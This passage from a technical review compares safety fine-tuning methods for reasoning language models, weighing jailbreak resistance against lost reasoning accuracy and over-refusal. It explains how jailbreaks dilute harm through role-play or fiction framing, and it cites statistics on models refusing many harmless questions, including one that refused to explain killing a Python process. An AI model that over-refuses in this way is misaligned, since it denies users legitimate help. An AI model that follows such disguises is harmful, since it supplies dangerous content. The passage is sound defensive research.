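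Their explanation is that refusing is a simple skill that needs few directions, while full fine-tuning changes the weights in many. In the 14B model, the change to most layers had an effective rank of about 40 to 100. They also analyse a simplified case, linear regression, in which a model that has mastered an old task trains on a new one until it fits perfectly. The new data contains a little random variation along the directions that the old task depends on. Because this variation has no bearing on the new task, full fine-tuning learns to ignore those directions and forgets the old task entirely. LoRA can't change that many directions at once. If the new task needs rank *r*<sub>new</sub>, the error on the old task is at most about

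$$C \cdot \frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{D}$$

where *C* is the error of a model that always predicts zero and *D* is roughly the number of directions that the old task relies on. With one unneeded rank, the bound is under 1% of *C* when *D* is 118.5, and about 6% when *D* is 15.5. Only the unneeded ranks do damage, and a complex skill such as reasoning can absorb it.

The theory predicts that LoRA helps less when the old skill is simple. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on a 1.5B chat model, using instruction-following as the old skill, and LoRA lost its advantage. But this model was also much smaller than the others, which could be the reason. The result for full fine-tuning assumes that training continues until it converges. A short run at a low learning rate stops well before that, which may be why Zhang and colleagues saw little loss with written traces, even though they don't mention using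 LoRA.

LoRA doesn't fix over-refusal. All nine models in the table above were trained with LoRA, and eight refused at least 32% of harmless questions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report tests on plain harmful requests and on reasoning, but none on harmless requests that look dangerous, and they left jailbreaks out of scope.

### Blank thoughts and stock thoughts

Gentle training protects reasoning much less reliably when the thought is blank.

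| Study | Thought | Training method | Harmless examples | Change in average reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Stock | All parameters, high rate | None | −31 points (s1.1-32B) |
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Stock | All parameters | None | Clear loss |
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Stock | LoRA | None | Little or none |
| Lee and colleagues, DirectRefusal | Stock | LoRA | None | −4.7 to +1.9 points |
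| Zhang and colleagues | Blank | Low rate, no LoRA mentioned | 100 | −19.1 to 0 points |
| Lee and colleagues, traces removed | Blank | LoRA | About half the set | −16.7 points (Qwen3-4B) |

The last row comes from an experiment in which Lee and colleagues deleted the traces from ThinkSafe's refusals but kept those for harmless requests. Qwen3-4B then averaged 57.8% on the reasoning tests, compared with 77.2% with all traces kept and 74.5% before any safety training. The same model scored 74.3% with DirectRefusal's stock thought. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of blank and stock thoughts, but training took about 15,000 updates with blank thoughts and only 625 with stock ones. The damage was also much smaller on some other models. The Llama-based 8B model scored 64.1% with blank thoughts, slightly more than with DirectRefusal.

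Lee and colleagues suggest that switching between thinking on harmless requests and not thinking on harmful ones may destabilise the model's reasoning, though they say their experiment doesn't isolate this effect. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this idea. After training on blank thoughts, their 32B model fell from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH-500 but improved slightly on LiveCodeBench, from 56.6% to 58.4%. Qwen3-14B's programming score collapsed instead, while its MATH-500 score fell by less than 2 points. It seems more likely that each model learned to skip its reasoning on some kinds of prompt than that training damaged its reasoning in general, which should have hurt performance on both tests.

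This may explain why the two kinds of bare refusal cause different problems. A model trained on blank thoughts learns to close the trace immediately, and if that habit spreads to mathematics, it gets problems wrong. A model trained on stock thoughts learns to write "I should not answer this question!" in the trace, and when that habit spreads, it refuses harmless questions. The over-refusal rates are consistent with this, at 2% to 10% for Zhang and colleagues' blank thoughts and 8% to 84% for DirectRefusal's stock thoughts, but the 100 harmless examples in their training sets for blank thoughts could account for much of the difference.

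### Why blank refusals can fail on plain requests

More surprisingly, training on blank thoughts also failed to stop some models from answering plain harmful questions. Zhang and colleagues' 7B model gave harmful answers to 31 of 50 such questions after this training, compared with 30 before. The Llama-based 8B model still gave harmful answers to 16 and the 32B model to 13, while Qwen3-14B gave none.

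One possible explanation is the way the test prompts ended. Some chat templates end the prompt with the marker that begins a trace. If the marker is followed by, say, a line break that never appeared in the training examples, the model may start reasoning as it did before this training instead of producing the blank refusal. A stock thought would be less vulnerable, since it is itself the beginning of a trace.

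The papers neither confirm nor rule out this explanation. Zhang and colleagues say they trained with each model's own chat template, but not whether their tests opened the thought. Lee and colleagues mention that the DeepSeek models leave out the opening marker by default, as they would if the prompt already supplied it. All three models on which blank refusals failed are DeepSeek models. However, attack success on the same 32B model after this training was at most 12.7% in Zhang and colleagues' preprint, against 26.7% in the final version. An opened thought can't explain that change unless the test procedure changed too.

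The harmless examples did change, which suggests a second explanation. In the final version, the harmful training prompts were all disguised and had blank thoughts, while the harmless ones were plain and had long thoughts. A model could fit this data by thinking whenever a question is plain, and it would then treat a plain harmful question like a harmless one. In the preprint, the harmless examples were maths problems, so the model had no such shortcut. This would explain why the 7B and 32B models did worse in the final version, but not why Qwen3-14B did well.

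Qwen3 may be a special case because it has a built-in non-thinking mode. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) found that Qwen3-8B is safer in this mode, scoring 0.90 out of 1 on requests involving deception, compared with 0.71 in thinking mode. Blank refusals may have pushed Qwen3-14B into non-thinking mode on many prompts, which would explain why attacks on it very rarely succeeded and why it scored poorly on programming.

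None of these explanations has been tested. A direct test would be to count how often each model leaves its trace blank, with and without an opened thought in the prompt.

### Is the loss of reasoning unavoidable?

Xue and Mirzasoleiman, Lee and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all trained models for reasoning first and safety second, and many of their models lost little or no reasoning ability. Huang and colleagues therefore went too far in concluding that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety when developers train in this order.

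Bare refusals may not always harm reasoning more than full traces do. When Lee and colleagues trained with LoRA, bare refusals did less harm on most Qwen3 models. Qwen3-14B lost 0.8 points with DirectRefusal (bare refusals) and 3.5 with SafeChain (full traces), and Qwen3-32B lost 0.3 and 2.9. However, Lee and colleagues used all 40,000 SafeChain examples, so the models trained for far longer on the full traces.

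Jiang and colleagues reported that training on SafeChain preserves performance on six reasoning benchmarks. Huang and colleagues dispute this, but they left SafeChain's harmless requests out of their training data. Jia and colleagues also found large losses from SafeChain on DeepSeek's 7B model, while Lee and colleagues, who used LoRA, found none on the same model.

Training on written traces can also reduce reasoning accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' study, training on Improved, Short or Template traces changed average reasoning accuracy by less than 2 points on the 7B and 32B DeepSeek models, but lowered it by 1.9 to 5.3 points on the Llama-based 8B model and by 1.0 to 3.4 points on Qwen3-14B. Some of these differences are within the tests' noise, but Lee and colleagues also found losses on the Llama-based model with DirectRefusal, SafeChain and STAR-1.

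Other changes to the training further reduce the loss of reasoning accuracy. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrote DirectRefusal to resemble the target model's own output, and average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher than with plain fine-tuning on the original. Jia and colleagues replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own safe responses. In their first comparison, on the 7B DeepSeek model with STAR-1 prompts, both safety and AIME accuracy improved.

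The loss of reasoning therefore depends heavily on the training method, and developers can often make it small. None of the models that Huang, Lee, Zhang and their colleagues trained on bare refusals kept its reasoning, resisted jailbreaks and also answered harmless questions. Qwen3-14B with blank thoughts came closest. Few attacks succeeded against it and its over-refusal rate was only 4.0%, but it lost most of its programming ability.

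## Is it the reasoning that helps, or whose style the trace is written in?

Developers usually copy full traces from a stronger model such as DeepSeek-R1. A student model trained on these traces learns both to reason about safety and to write like the stronger model. Either could explain why long traces do better or worse than short ones.

The effects of reasoning and style are hard to separate because the training loss depends on both. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token, measures how unfamiliar a text is to a model. For Qwen3-1.7B, Lee and colleagues measured a perplexity of 7.35 on STAR-1's traces, which came from DeepSeek-R1, and 1.55 on ThinkSafe's, which Qwen3-1.7B wrote itself. A 400-token trace would therefore start with a total loss of about 800 if DeepSeek-R1 wrote it and about 175 if Qwen3-1.7B did. A 155-token trace as unfamiliar as STAR-1's would start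 at about 310. Training on a long trace in the model's own words can therefore require less change to the model than training on a short one from another model.

### How ThinkSafe works

ThinkSafe makes the student the author of its own training data.

1. Take the harmful and harmless prompts from SafeChain.
2. Before each harmful prompt, insert the line "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt."
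3. Have the student write one trace and answer for every prompt.
4. Discard any response that Llama-Guard-3 labels unsafe.
5. Delete the inserted line and train the student on what remains, for three epochs with LoRA.

With the line inserted, most models readily refuse harmful requests. The guard rejected fewer than 0.4% of the responses to harmful prompts from the 4B and 8B Qwen3 models, though it rejected 12.9% from DeepSeek's 1.5B model. Lee and colleagues hypothesise that reasoning models still know which requests are harmful, but their training to follow instructions suppresses this knowledge. The high acceptance rate is weak evidence for that, because the inserted line reveals the verdict. The results after training are better evidence, because the models no longer see the line. Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers, averaged over three tests, fell from 26.0% to 5.6%, and it refused only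 1.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, so it was distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones without the line.

The wording of the line matters more than its position. Qwen3-0.6B became about as safe when the line came after the prompt, but less safe when the line asked it to evaluate the risks or examine the user's intent before refusing. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra task weakened the instruction to refuse.

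Llama-Guard-3 both filtered the training data and scored the harmful answers, which could have made the method look better than it is. But when the team filtered with WildGuard instead and kept Llama-Guard-3 as the judge, the results barely changed.

### The closest acceptable target

Lee and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for self-written data. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how improbable a model *p* finds responses drawn from a target distribution *q*, relative to how probable *q* itself makes them:

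$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same. Let α be the probability that the guard accepts a response from *p*, and let *p*⁺ be the model's own distribution after filtering, which means setting rejected responses to zero and dividing the rest by α. The lemma states that, of all targets containing only accepted responses, *p*⁺ is the one closest to *p*. The proof is short, because any such target satisfies

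$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^{+})$$

The first term is the same for every target, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*⁺.

Suppose a model has three possible responses to a harmful request. The invented numbers below compare three targets for it.

| Response | Model before training | Own responses, filtered | Own responses with the inserted line, filtered | Another model's refusals |
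|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful guide | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal in the model's usual style | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Refusal in an unfamiliar style | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| KL divergence from the model before training | 0 | 2.30 | 2.33 | 3.45 |

The guard accepts 10% of the model's responses, so every safe target has a KL divergence from the model of at least log 10, or 2.30 nats. That much change is needed to stop the model writing the harmful guide. Copying the other model adds 1.15 nats, all from changing how the model refuses.

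ThinkSafe uses the target with the inserted line. The line shifts the model's style a little, so the result is slightly worse than the optimum, and a theorem in the paper bounds this distortion. The line is worth inserting because without it, this model would produce nine harmful guides for every refusal.

The lemma treats every accepted response as equally good, so it gives no reason to prefer a reasoned refusal to a curt one. It also covers only the prompts in the training set, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't establish that preservation carries over to other kinds of prompt. Experiments are needed to show whether a small divergence on harmful requests protects a model's mathematical ability.

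### Self-written traces against external ones

The table compares ThinkSafe with training on external traces. Each cell gives the average rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, followed in brackets by the change in average reasoning accuracy, in points.

| Model | Before | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.6% | 60.4% (−5.1) | 48.4% (−3.3) | 37.4% (−1.0) |
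| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6% | 49.6% (−3.9) | 30.6% (+0.2) | 22.5% (−0.5) |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8% | 41.5% (−0.5) | 24.9% (+0.2) | 5.8% (+2.7) |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 38.9% (+2.6) | 18.3% (+2.5) | 5.6% (+2.3) |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 67.0% | 61.0% (−0.2) | 63.1% (−1.6) | 55.9% (+3.5) |
| R1-Distill 7B | 57.9% | 50.5% (+0.1) | 49.9% (−1.0) | 39.2% (+0.4) |
| R1-Distill 8B (Llama) | 52.0% | 44.4% (−3.6) | 14.1% (−3.2) | 24.9% (−0.1) |

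ThinkSafe never lowered reasoning accuracy by more than a point, and it led to the fewest harmful answers on six of the seven models. On the Llama-based 8B model, STAR-1 was safer but lowered reasoning accuracy by 3.2 points and led the model to refuse 12.0% of harmless questions, compared with 1.6% for ThinkSafe.

The advantage in reasoning is smaller than one might expect from the perplexity figures. STAR-1's traces had much higher perplexity under Qwen3-1.7B than the model's own traces, yet training on STAR-1 did not make its reasoning worse. With only 1,000 examples, LoRA and a low learning rate, the training may have changed the model too little for the difference in style to matter.

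Authorship doesn't explain all of the safety advantage either, because the external traces were generated without ThinkSafe's inserted line telling the model to refuse. Lee and colleagues also trained the student on its own responses generated without that line, keeping a prompt only if all five sampled responses passed the guard. Their "safety average" is the mean of the three harmful-answer rates and the over-refusal rate on XSTest, so lower is better. For Qwen3-8B it was 19.6% before training, 29.4% after SafeChain, 21.3% after training on its own responses without the line, and 4.5% after ThinkSafe. Switching from SafeChain's teacher to the student as author lowered the average by about 8 points, and telling the student to refuse lowered it by another 17.

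Part of those 17 points may come from the five-out-of-five rule, which keeps a prompt only if the guard accepts all five of the model's responses. If the guard accepts a fraction α of the model's responses to a prompt, the prompt is kept with probability α⁵. That probability is 77% when α is 95%, but only 1 in 100,000 when α is 10%. The rule therefore discards the prompts from which the model could learn the most. Resampling each prompt until one response passed would have tested the lemma's ideal target more fairly.

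### Removing the reasoning

Qwen3-4B lost much of its reasoning accuracy when the traces were deleted from ThinkSafe's refusals. The same deletion tests whether the reasoning matters for safety, because the student still wrote the refusals. The table gives the safety average.

| Model | Before training | With traces | Refusal traces removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | 43.7% | 29.5% | 44.4% |
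| R1-Distill 8B (Llama) | 39.1% | 19.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2% | 29.6% | 27.0% |

Because over-refusal makes up a quarter of this average, a higher figure could mean more harmful answers or more refusals of harmless questions. The paper breaks the average down for the models trained with traces but not for those trained without them, though the known components still narrow the possible explanations.

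With traces, the 7B model gave harmful answers to 39.2% of requests and refused 0.4% of harmless questions. For the average to reach 44.4% with blank refusals, harmful answers must have risen to about 59% if over-refusal stayed the same, or over-refusal to about 60% if harmful answers stayed the same. The first is much more likely, because about half the training set was harmless requests with helpful answers, which usually keeps over-refusal low. Zhang and colleagues also found that blank refusals left their 7B model as easy to attack as before, with little over-refusal. A rate of 59% is close to the 57.9% before any safety training, so the blank refusals probably taught this model almost nothing.

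For the 8B model, the same calculation gives either a rise in harmful answers from 24.9% to about 44% or a rise in over-refusal from 1.6% to about 60%. The rise in harmful answers is again the more likely cause.

Removing the traces must have reduced harmful answers on Qwen3-0.6B. Over-refusal was only 6.4% with traces, so eliminating it would have lowered the average by 1.6 points, but the average fell by about 2.6. The rate of harmful answers therefore dropped by more than a point, and by even more if some over-refusal remained. This contradicts the claim in the paper's appendix that removing traces "consistently" makes the Qwen models less safe, although Qwen3-4B did give more harmful answers without them.

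Reasoning in the training data therefore made at least some models safer when the author stayed the same. The experiment compared full traces only with blank ones, so a sentence or two of reasoning might have been enough. The model also might not use the trace to make its decision. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora) found that the decision is already strongly encoded at the beginning of thinking.

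### Swapping the author

Lee and colleagues also ran the opposite test, in which the refusals keep their reasoning but another model writes them. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek's 1.5B model, which are similar in size, on each other's ThinkSafe data. Both models lost reasoning accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B fell 22.6 points to about 42%, below the 54% its teacher scored before safety training. A mismatch between the two models can explain the DeepSeek model's loss, but a weak teacher can't, because its teacher was the better reasoner.

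The DeepSeek model's safety average, however, improved more with Qwen3-1.7B's data (14.3 points) than with its own (8.0 points). Larger models showed the same pattern. DeepSeek's 7B model improved by 25.3 points (the paper writes "25.3%") with data from Qwen3-8B and by 14.3 with its own, and the larger gain again came with worse reasoning. Self-written traces can only be as good as the student's own refusals, and DeepSeek's small model often failed to refuse even when told to.

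Using a larger teacher model from the same family didn't reliably help. Lee and colleagues divide the gain in reasoning by the gain in safety for those runs, and the ratio was higher when DeepSeek's 1.5B model trained on data it had written itself. But the ratio can also rise because safety improved less, so it is a poor guide to which data a developer should use.

### Rewriting external traces in the model's own style

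A third approach keeps the external data but rewords it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (DGR) gives the student each external trace and asks it to express the reasoning "in your own words", then does the same for the answer. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or contains phrases such as "let me rewrite", DGR uses the original text instead.

The experiments used s1.1-7B, a smaller version of Huang and colleagues' main model. Training updated all its parameters, at the same high learning rate as in Huang and colleagues' work. The training sets included DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, which has 959 examples. Each R1-ACT trace contains a statement of the problem and an assessment of its harmfulness, followed by either a stop or a solution. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to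 38.3% of harmful requests.

| Training set | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe responses, original text | Safe responses, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

DirectRefusal is the most useful case because its thought was a single sentence both before and after rewriting. In the printed example, "I should not answer this question!" became "For safety, I must not answer this question." Training on the original text lowered reasoning accuracy by 39.3 points, and rewriting recovered 30.2 of them, about three quarters. On the 32B version of the model, it recovered 13.1 of 21.4 points. So most of the loss could be avoided without lengthening the safety reasoning.

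Matching the student's style may not explain all of the benefit, since rewriting also replaced one stock sentence, repeated a thousand times, with many different sentences. A model that never learned a fixed phrase should be less likely to insert one in the middle of a maths problem. Training on rewrites by a different model would show which of the two matters, because they would add the same variety without matching the student's style.

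Matching the style did not improve safety with DirectRefusal. The share of harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 1.2% to 8.8% for the 7B model and from 8.4% to 18.0% for the 32B model. The clearest gain was with STAR-1, where the share of harmful answers to plain BeaverTails questions fell from 17.1% to 4.8%. But the rewritten STAR-1 traces don't isolate the effect of style, because in the printed example the rewrite turns a conversational trace into a terse summary with headings for the decision and the plan.

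These safety figures are also hard to interpret because the paper gives over-refusal rates only for the original sets. After training on the original DirectRefusal or STAR-1, the model refused about half of XSTest's harmless questions. After training on the rewritten sets, it may have let some attacks through because it refused less indiscriminately, but this is a guess.

The DGR paper attributes the loss of reasoning to a shift away from the model's original distribution. Its evidence is that as more of the 600 training examples were rewritten, the trained model's answers to maths problems became more similar to the original model's, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. This is a good sign that rewriting helps, but a weak test of the explanation, because a model that starts refusing maths problems will both get them wrong and write something unlike its earlier answers, whatever caused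 the refusals.

A comparison with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA, is even less informative. Training on the original DirectRefusal left all three main safety scores unchanged, which suggests that it hardly changed the model. With rewritten data, the model gave safe responses 98.7% of the time and kept its reasoning accuracy. Xue and Mirzasoleiman got a similar result from LoRA with the original data, so rewriting may not be necessary when training is gentle.

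### When self-written data still does damage

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, show that a model can lose abilities even when it is trained on its own words. They collected a model's refusals of plain harmful requests and trained it to give the same refusals to jailbroken versions. For gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI reasoning model, accuracy fell to single digits on GPQA, MATH-500 and a test of following instructions, and over-refusal rose. This happened even though the training used LoRA, which limits the weight updates. The training set consisted of 100 harmful requests and their jailbroken versions. The paper mentions no harmless examples, and their absence may explain the over-refusal.

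Han and colleagues did better with the same requests by sampling new responses throughout training. At each step, the current model responds to the jailbroken request, and a frozen copy of the original model, which is given only the plain request, scores every token of the response. Training then raises the probability of the tokens to which the copy assigns high probability. With this method, gpt-oss-20b kept much more of its ability and refused fewer harmless requests.

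One reason may be that a fixed set of self-written responses becomes less typical of the model as training changes it, a limitation that Lee and colleagues also acknowledge in ThinkSafe. When they tried a similar method with fresh responses on Qwen3-0.6B, the safety average was 28.9%, against 29.6% for ThinkSafe, and reasoning accuracy was 45.7%, against 44.0%. But training took 37 hours, while ThinkSafe took 3, including the time to generate its data. Keeping ThinkSafe's fixed data but training the model to match the original model's token probabilities on harmless requests achieved about as much in three and a half hours, with a safety average of 26.4% and reasoning accuracy of 45.5%.

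## How much safety reasoning is enough?

Some teams have trained models on very little safety reasoning, such as an eight-token opening phrase or a one-sentence verdict, with surprisingly good results. But Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RAPO* that a model needs more safety reasoning to resist more elaborate jailbreaks.

### How long traces go wrong

The argument for less safety reasoning starts with DeepSeek-R1's own refusals. Zhang and colleagues trained models on its default traces, but the models stayed easy to attack even though a guard model had screened out the unsafe responses. To find out why, the team had OpenAI's o3 model check each response for five faults, which they call risky patterns. The invented examples below disguise the earlier request about a flatmate's messages as a scene for a crime novel.

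| Risky pattern | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of safety awareness | The trace never recognises the request as harmful | "The detective needs a believable way in. Let me plan the steps." |
| Strong vacillation | The trace recognises the harm but considers giving the harmful content anyway | "This invades someone's privacy, but it's only a novel, so maybe real steps are fine." |
| Weak vacillation | The trace rejects the harmful content but considers going along with the disguise | "I can't give real steps, but I could still write the scene in the detective's voice." |
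| Harmful additions | The trace includes details that would help with the harmful goal | "I should refuse, because the usual way in is…" |
| Reasoning-answer inconsistency | The answer contradicts the trace | The trace decides to refuse, and the answer gives the steps. |

One fault, weak vacillation, doubled as a share of the responses after the guard filtered them. This would happen if the guard threw out half of the responses but none with weak vacillation.

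To test whether this fault matters, the team trained the 7B DeepSeek model on three sets of 250 examples. The first was a sample of the filtered responses. The second left out every response with a risky pattern other than weak vacillation, but this did not lower attack success. The third also left out responses with weak vacillation, and attack success fell from 45% to 21%. If the test had 100 trials, which would fit these percentages, the drop is almost four standard errors and unlikely to be chance.

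It's less certain that the wavering itself caused the damage. Only 6.6% of the responses were free of all five faults, and these probably came from prompts with simpler disguises, so the sets may have differed in their prompts as well as their reasoning. Wavering is still a plausible cause, because a model trained on weak, wavering reasoning learns to play the villain while leaving out the dangerous part, and it then has to judge correctly every time which part is dangerous.

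This is an argument against wavering more than against length, since the long Improved traces worked about as well as the Short ones.

### Early tests without training

In February 2025, Jiang and colleagues had already tried changing how long DeepSeek's R1 models think, without training them. They compared three settings with the default:

- **ZeroThink** forces the trace to be blank.
- **LessThink** replaces the trace with a stock thought, in which the model decides it can answer "without thinking much".
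- **MoreThink** stops the model from ending its trace, sometimes adding "Wait", until it has tried ten times or written 10,000 tokens.

All three made the models safer, and ZeroThink worked best. Since both less and more thinking helped, length can't be the whole explanation. Unsafe responses also tended to be longer than safe ones, but this is weak evidence about reasoning, because a harmful guide is usually longer than a refusal.

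*SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of these tests and added a third, in which the trace opens with "Let's think about safety first" and the model continues it. The table gives the average rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT and BeaverTails, and then average accuracy on AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500.

| DeepSeek model | Default | ZeroThink | LessThink | Safety phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
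| 1.5B | 55.0% / 52.2% | 6.9% / 37.0% | 34.8% / 37.8% | 38.9% / 49.5% |
| 7B | 45.3% / 65.3% | 4.3% / 47.3% | 15.2% / 40.8% | 18.5% / 64.7% |
| 14B | 32.9% / 75.6% | 4.3% / 45.5% | 5.0% / 47.0% | 13.3% / 76.1% |
| 32B | 25.9% / 74.9% | 3.0% / 55.2% | 4.5% / 49.9% | 11.8% / 74.1% |

ZeroThink, which prevents the model from reasoning, is the safest setting but severely reduces its performance on reasoning tasks. The safety phrase removes more than half of the harmful answers on the three larger models with almost no loss of accuracy.

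The 7B model gave no harmful answers on StrongREJECT when ZeroThink forced its trace to be blank. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model to leave its trace blank, it still answered most plain harmful questions. This was probably because the trained model often started thinking anyway, not because of the blank trace itself.

### SafePath: eight tokens

Jeung and colleagues then trained models to write the phrase themselves. For a harmful prompt, the loss covers only the phrase's eight tokens, so the training target includes no closing marker, analysis or refusal. Training the 7B model took 400 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and about four minutes. The Llama-based 8B model trained for only 20 steps, on an even mix of harmful prompts and maths problems.

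| Model and training | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Attack success, PAIR | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 49.2% | 66.3% | 94.8% | 54.6% | 46.7% |
| 7B, DirectRefusal | 26.0% | 63.8% | 85.0% | 38.9% | 26.7% |
| 7B, SafeChain | 32.5% | 66.3% | 92.6% | 49.5% | 43.3% |
| 7B, SafePath | 10.4% | 27.5% | 94.4% | 51.0% | 46.7% |
| 8B, before | 37.3% | 95.0% | 90.4% | 44.4% | 53.3% |
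| 8B, DirectRefusal | 20.8% | 88.5% | 86.6% | 41.4% | 36.7% |
| 8B, SafeChain | 17.3% | 91.3% | 86.2% | 43.4% | 36.7% |
| 8B, SafePath | 0.0% | 26.3% | 84.0% | 48.0% | 50.0% |

SafePath was safer than both alternatives and mostly preserved the models' reasoning ability, although the 8B model lost 6.4 points on MATH-500. The main comparison doesn't include over-refusal.

SafePath trains the model on only a short safety phrase at the start of its reasoning trace. The model writes the rest of the trace freely and often repeats the phrase. The 8B model wrote it 1.7 times per response on StrongREJECT and more than eight times under PAIR. SafePath therefore shows that developers can train on very little safety reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model needs only a little when it answers.

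The wording of the phrase matters a lot. Jeung and colleagues trained the 8B model on two more decisive openings, using the same settings.

| Opening | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 36.2% | 90.4% | 53.3% |
| "Let's think about safety first" | 7.7% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| "I think it's a harmful request" | 2.7% | 47.6% | 30.0% |
| "I can't answer this question for safety reasons" | 2.0% | 75.8% | 36.7% |

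The decisive openings, such as "I can't answer this question", were safer than the original "Let's think about safety first" but made the model much worse at maths. All three openings can appear in response to harmless questions, and the original appeared in about one in five maths problems. After writing the original, the model can still go on to do a harmless currency conversion, but "I can't answer this question" is already a refusal.

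The timing of a safety reminder also matters. In the tests without training, the team also put the reminder at the end of the trace instead of the start, by which point the model had usually planned its answer. On the 7B model, the rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT was 30.4 points higher with the late reminder than with the early one, at about 45%, close to the 49% with no reminder.

### R1-ACT: one sentence of judgement

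In *R1-ACT*, Kim and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that reasoning models can already recognise harmful requests but don't use this knowledge while solving a task. They gave two DeepSeek models 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts and compared the probabilities of the words "harmful" and "benign" after "I think this instruction is". The models separated the two sets of prompts about as well as ordinary chat models did. Asking the 7B model to classify each request before responding cut its compliance with harmful requests from 80.2% to 54.6%.

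Their training data makes this judgement a fixed step. Each trace for a harmful request has three parts:

1. The first sentence of a DeepSeek model's original trace, which usually restates the request.
2. One sentence by GPT-4o that begins "I think this instruction is" and gives a verdict with a reason.
3. A stock sentence saying that no further consideration is necessary.

For harmful requests, the answer is empty. For harmless requests, a verdict that the instruction is not harmful comes first, followed by normal reasoning and a helpful answer. The set has about 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Its examples average 171 tokens, compared with 359 for STAR-1.

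The table compares models trained on the two sets. Compliance is the share of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts that the model went along with.

| DeepSeek model | Compliance, STAR-1 | Compliance, R1-ACT | Over-refusal, STAR-1 | Over-refusal, R1-ACT | Reasoning: before / STAR-1 / R1-ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 44.4% | 11.6% | 66.0% | 52.8% | 36.1 / 40.0 / 36.3% |
| 7B | 51.2% | 31.6% | 33.2% | 30.4% | 72.6 / 71.2 / 69.5% |
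| 8B (Llama) | 36.4% | 21.2% | 22.0% | 12.0% | 58.1 / 56.0 / 59.8% |
| 14B | 43.6% | 23.2% | 12.0% | 15.6% | 74.4 / 74.8 / 74.6% |

On jailbreak prompts, R1-ACT's one sentence of judgement did better than STAR-1's longer deliberation on all four models. Part of this advantage may come from measuring compliance rather than safety, since a response can comply with a prompt without containing anything dangerous. In and colleagues describe R1-ACT only as competitive with STAR-1 when GPT-4o judged safety instead.

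They also added the method's components one at a time, which separates the effect of the trace from that of the harmless examples. Each cell gives the 7B model's result first, then the 8B model's.

| Training data | Compliance with harmful requests | Over-refusal | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% / 79.4% | 0.4% / 0.4% | 72.6% / 58.1% |
| Refusals without the trace structure | 3.3% / 2.1% | 45.2% / 34.8% | 55.8% / 54.1% |
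| Refusals with the three-part trace | 4.1% / 7.8% | 77.6% / 74.8% | 69.8% / 58.7% |
| The same plus 100 harmless requests | 17.1% / 9.8% | 30.4% / 12.0% | 69.5% / 59.8% |

Adding the trace to refusals didn't make the models refuse more harmful requests than training on refusals alone. It preserved their reasoning ability, but it made over-refusal much worse until the team added harmless examples. The over-refusal makes sense, because a model that has only seen "I think this instruction is" followed by "harmful" learns to repeat the phrase instead of judging the request.

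The trace doesn't protect reasoning under all training conditions, either. The training by In and colleagues used QLoRA at a low learning rate. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* used much harsher training, and a 7B model trained on the same data lost almost 37 points.

When a model judges a request in a single sentence, its response depends on that sentence being right. The 7B model judged a question about making chlorine gas at home to be harmless because it was "purely for educational purposes". It also refused to explain how to kill a Python process. With more reasoning, the model might have caught either mistake.

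### RAPO: more reasoning for harder prompts

Wei and colleagues argue that one sentence of judgement is too weak when the prompt is complex. They treat the trace as a set of examples that the model learns from as it reads. In a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models, reading examples can have the same effect as one step of training on them. Each safety sentence in the trace then acts like a training example labelled "refuse".

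Suppose that a prompt mixes one harmful goal, *c*<sub>0</sub>, with *k* harmless wrapping elements, such as a role-play or a coding task:

$$x_0 = \frac{1}{k+1}(c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_k)$$

The model gives the bare harmful goal a danger score of δ, between 0 and 1, and gives the wrapping zero. It refuses when the score reaches δ. The whole prompt scores only δ/(*k*+1), so the disguise works by dilution. After *t* safety sentences, each adding to the score at a rate η, the prompt scores

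$$\frac{\delta + \eta t(1-\delta)}{k+1}$$

and this reaches δ only when

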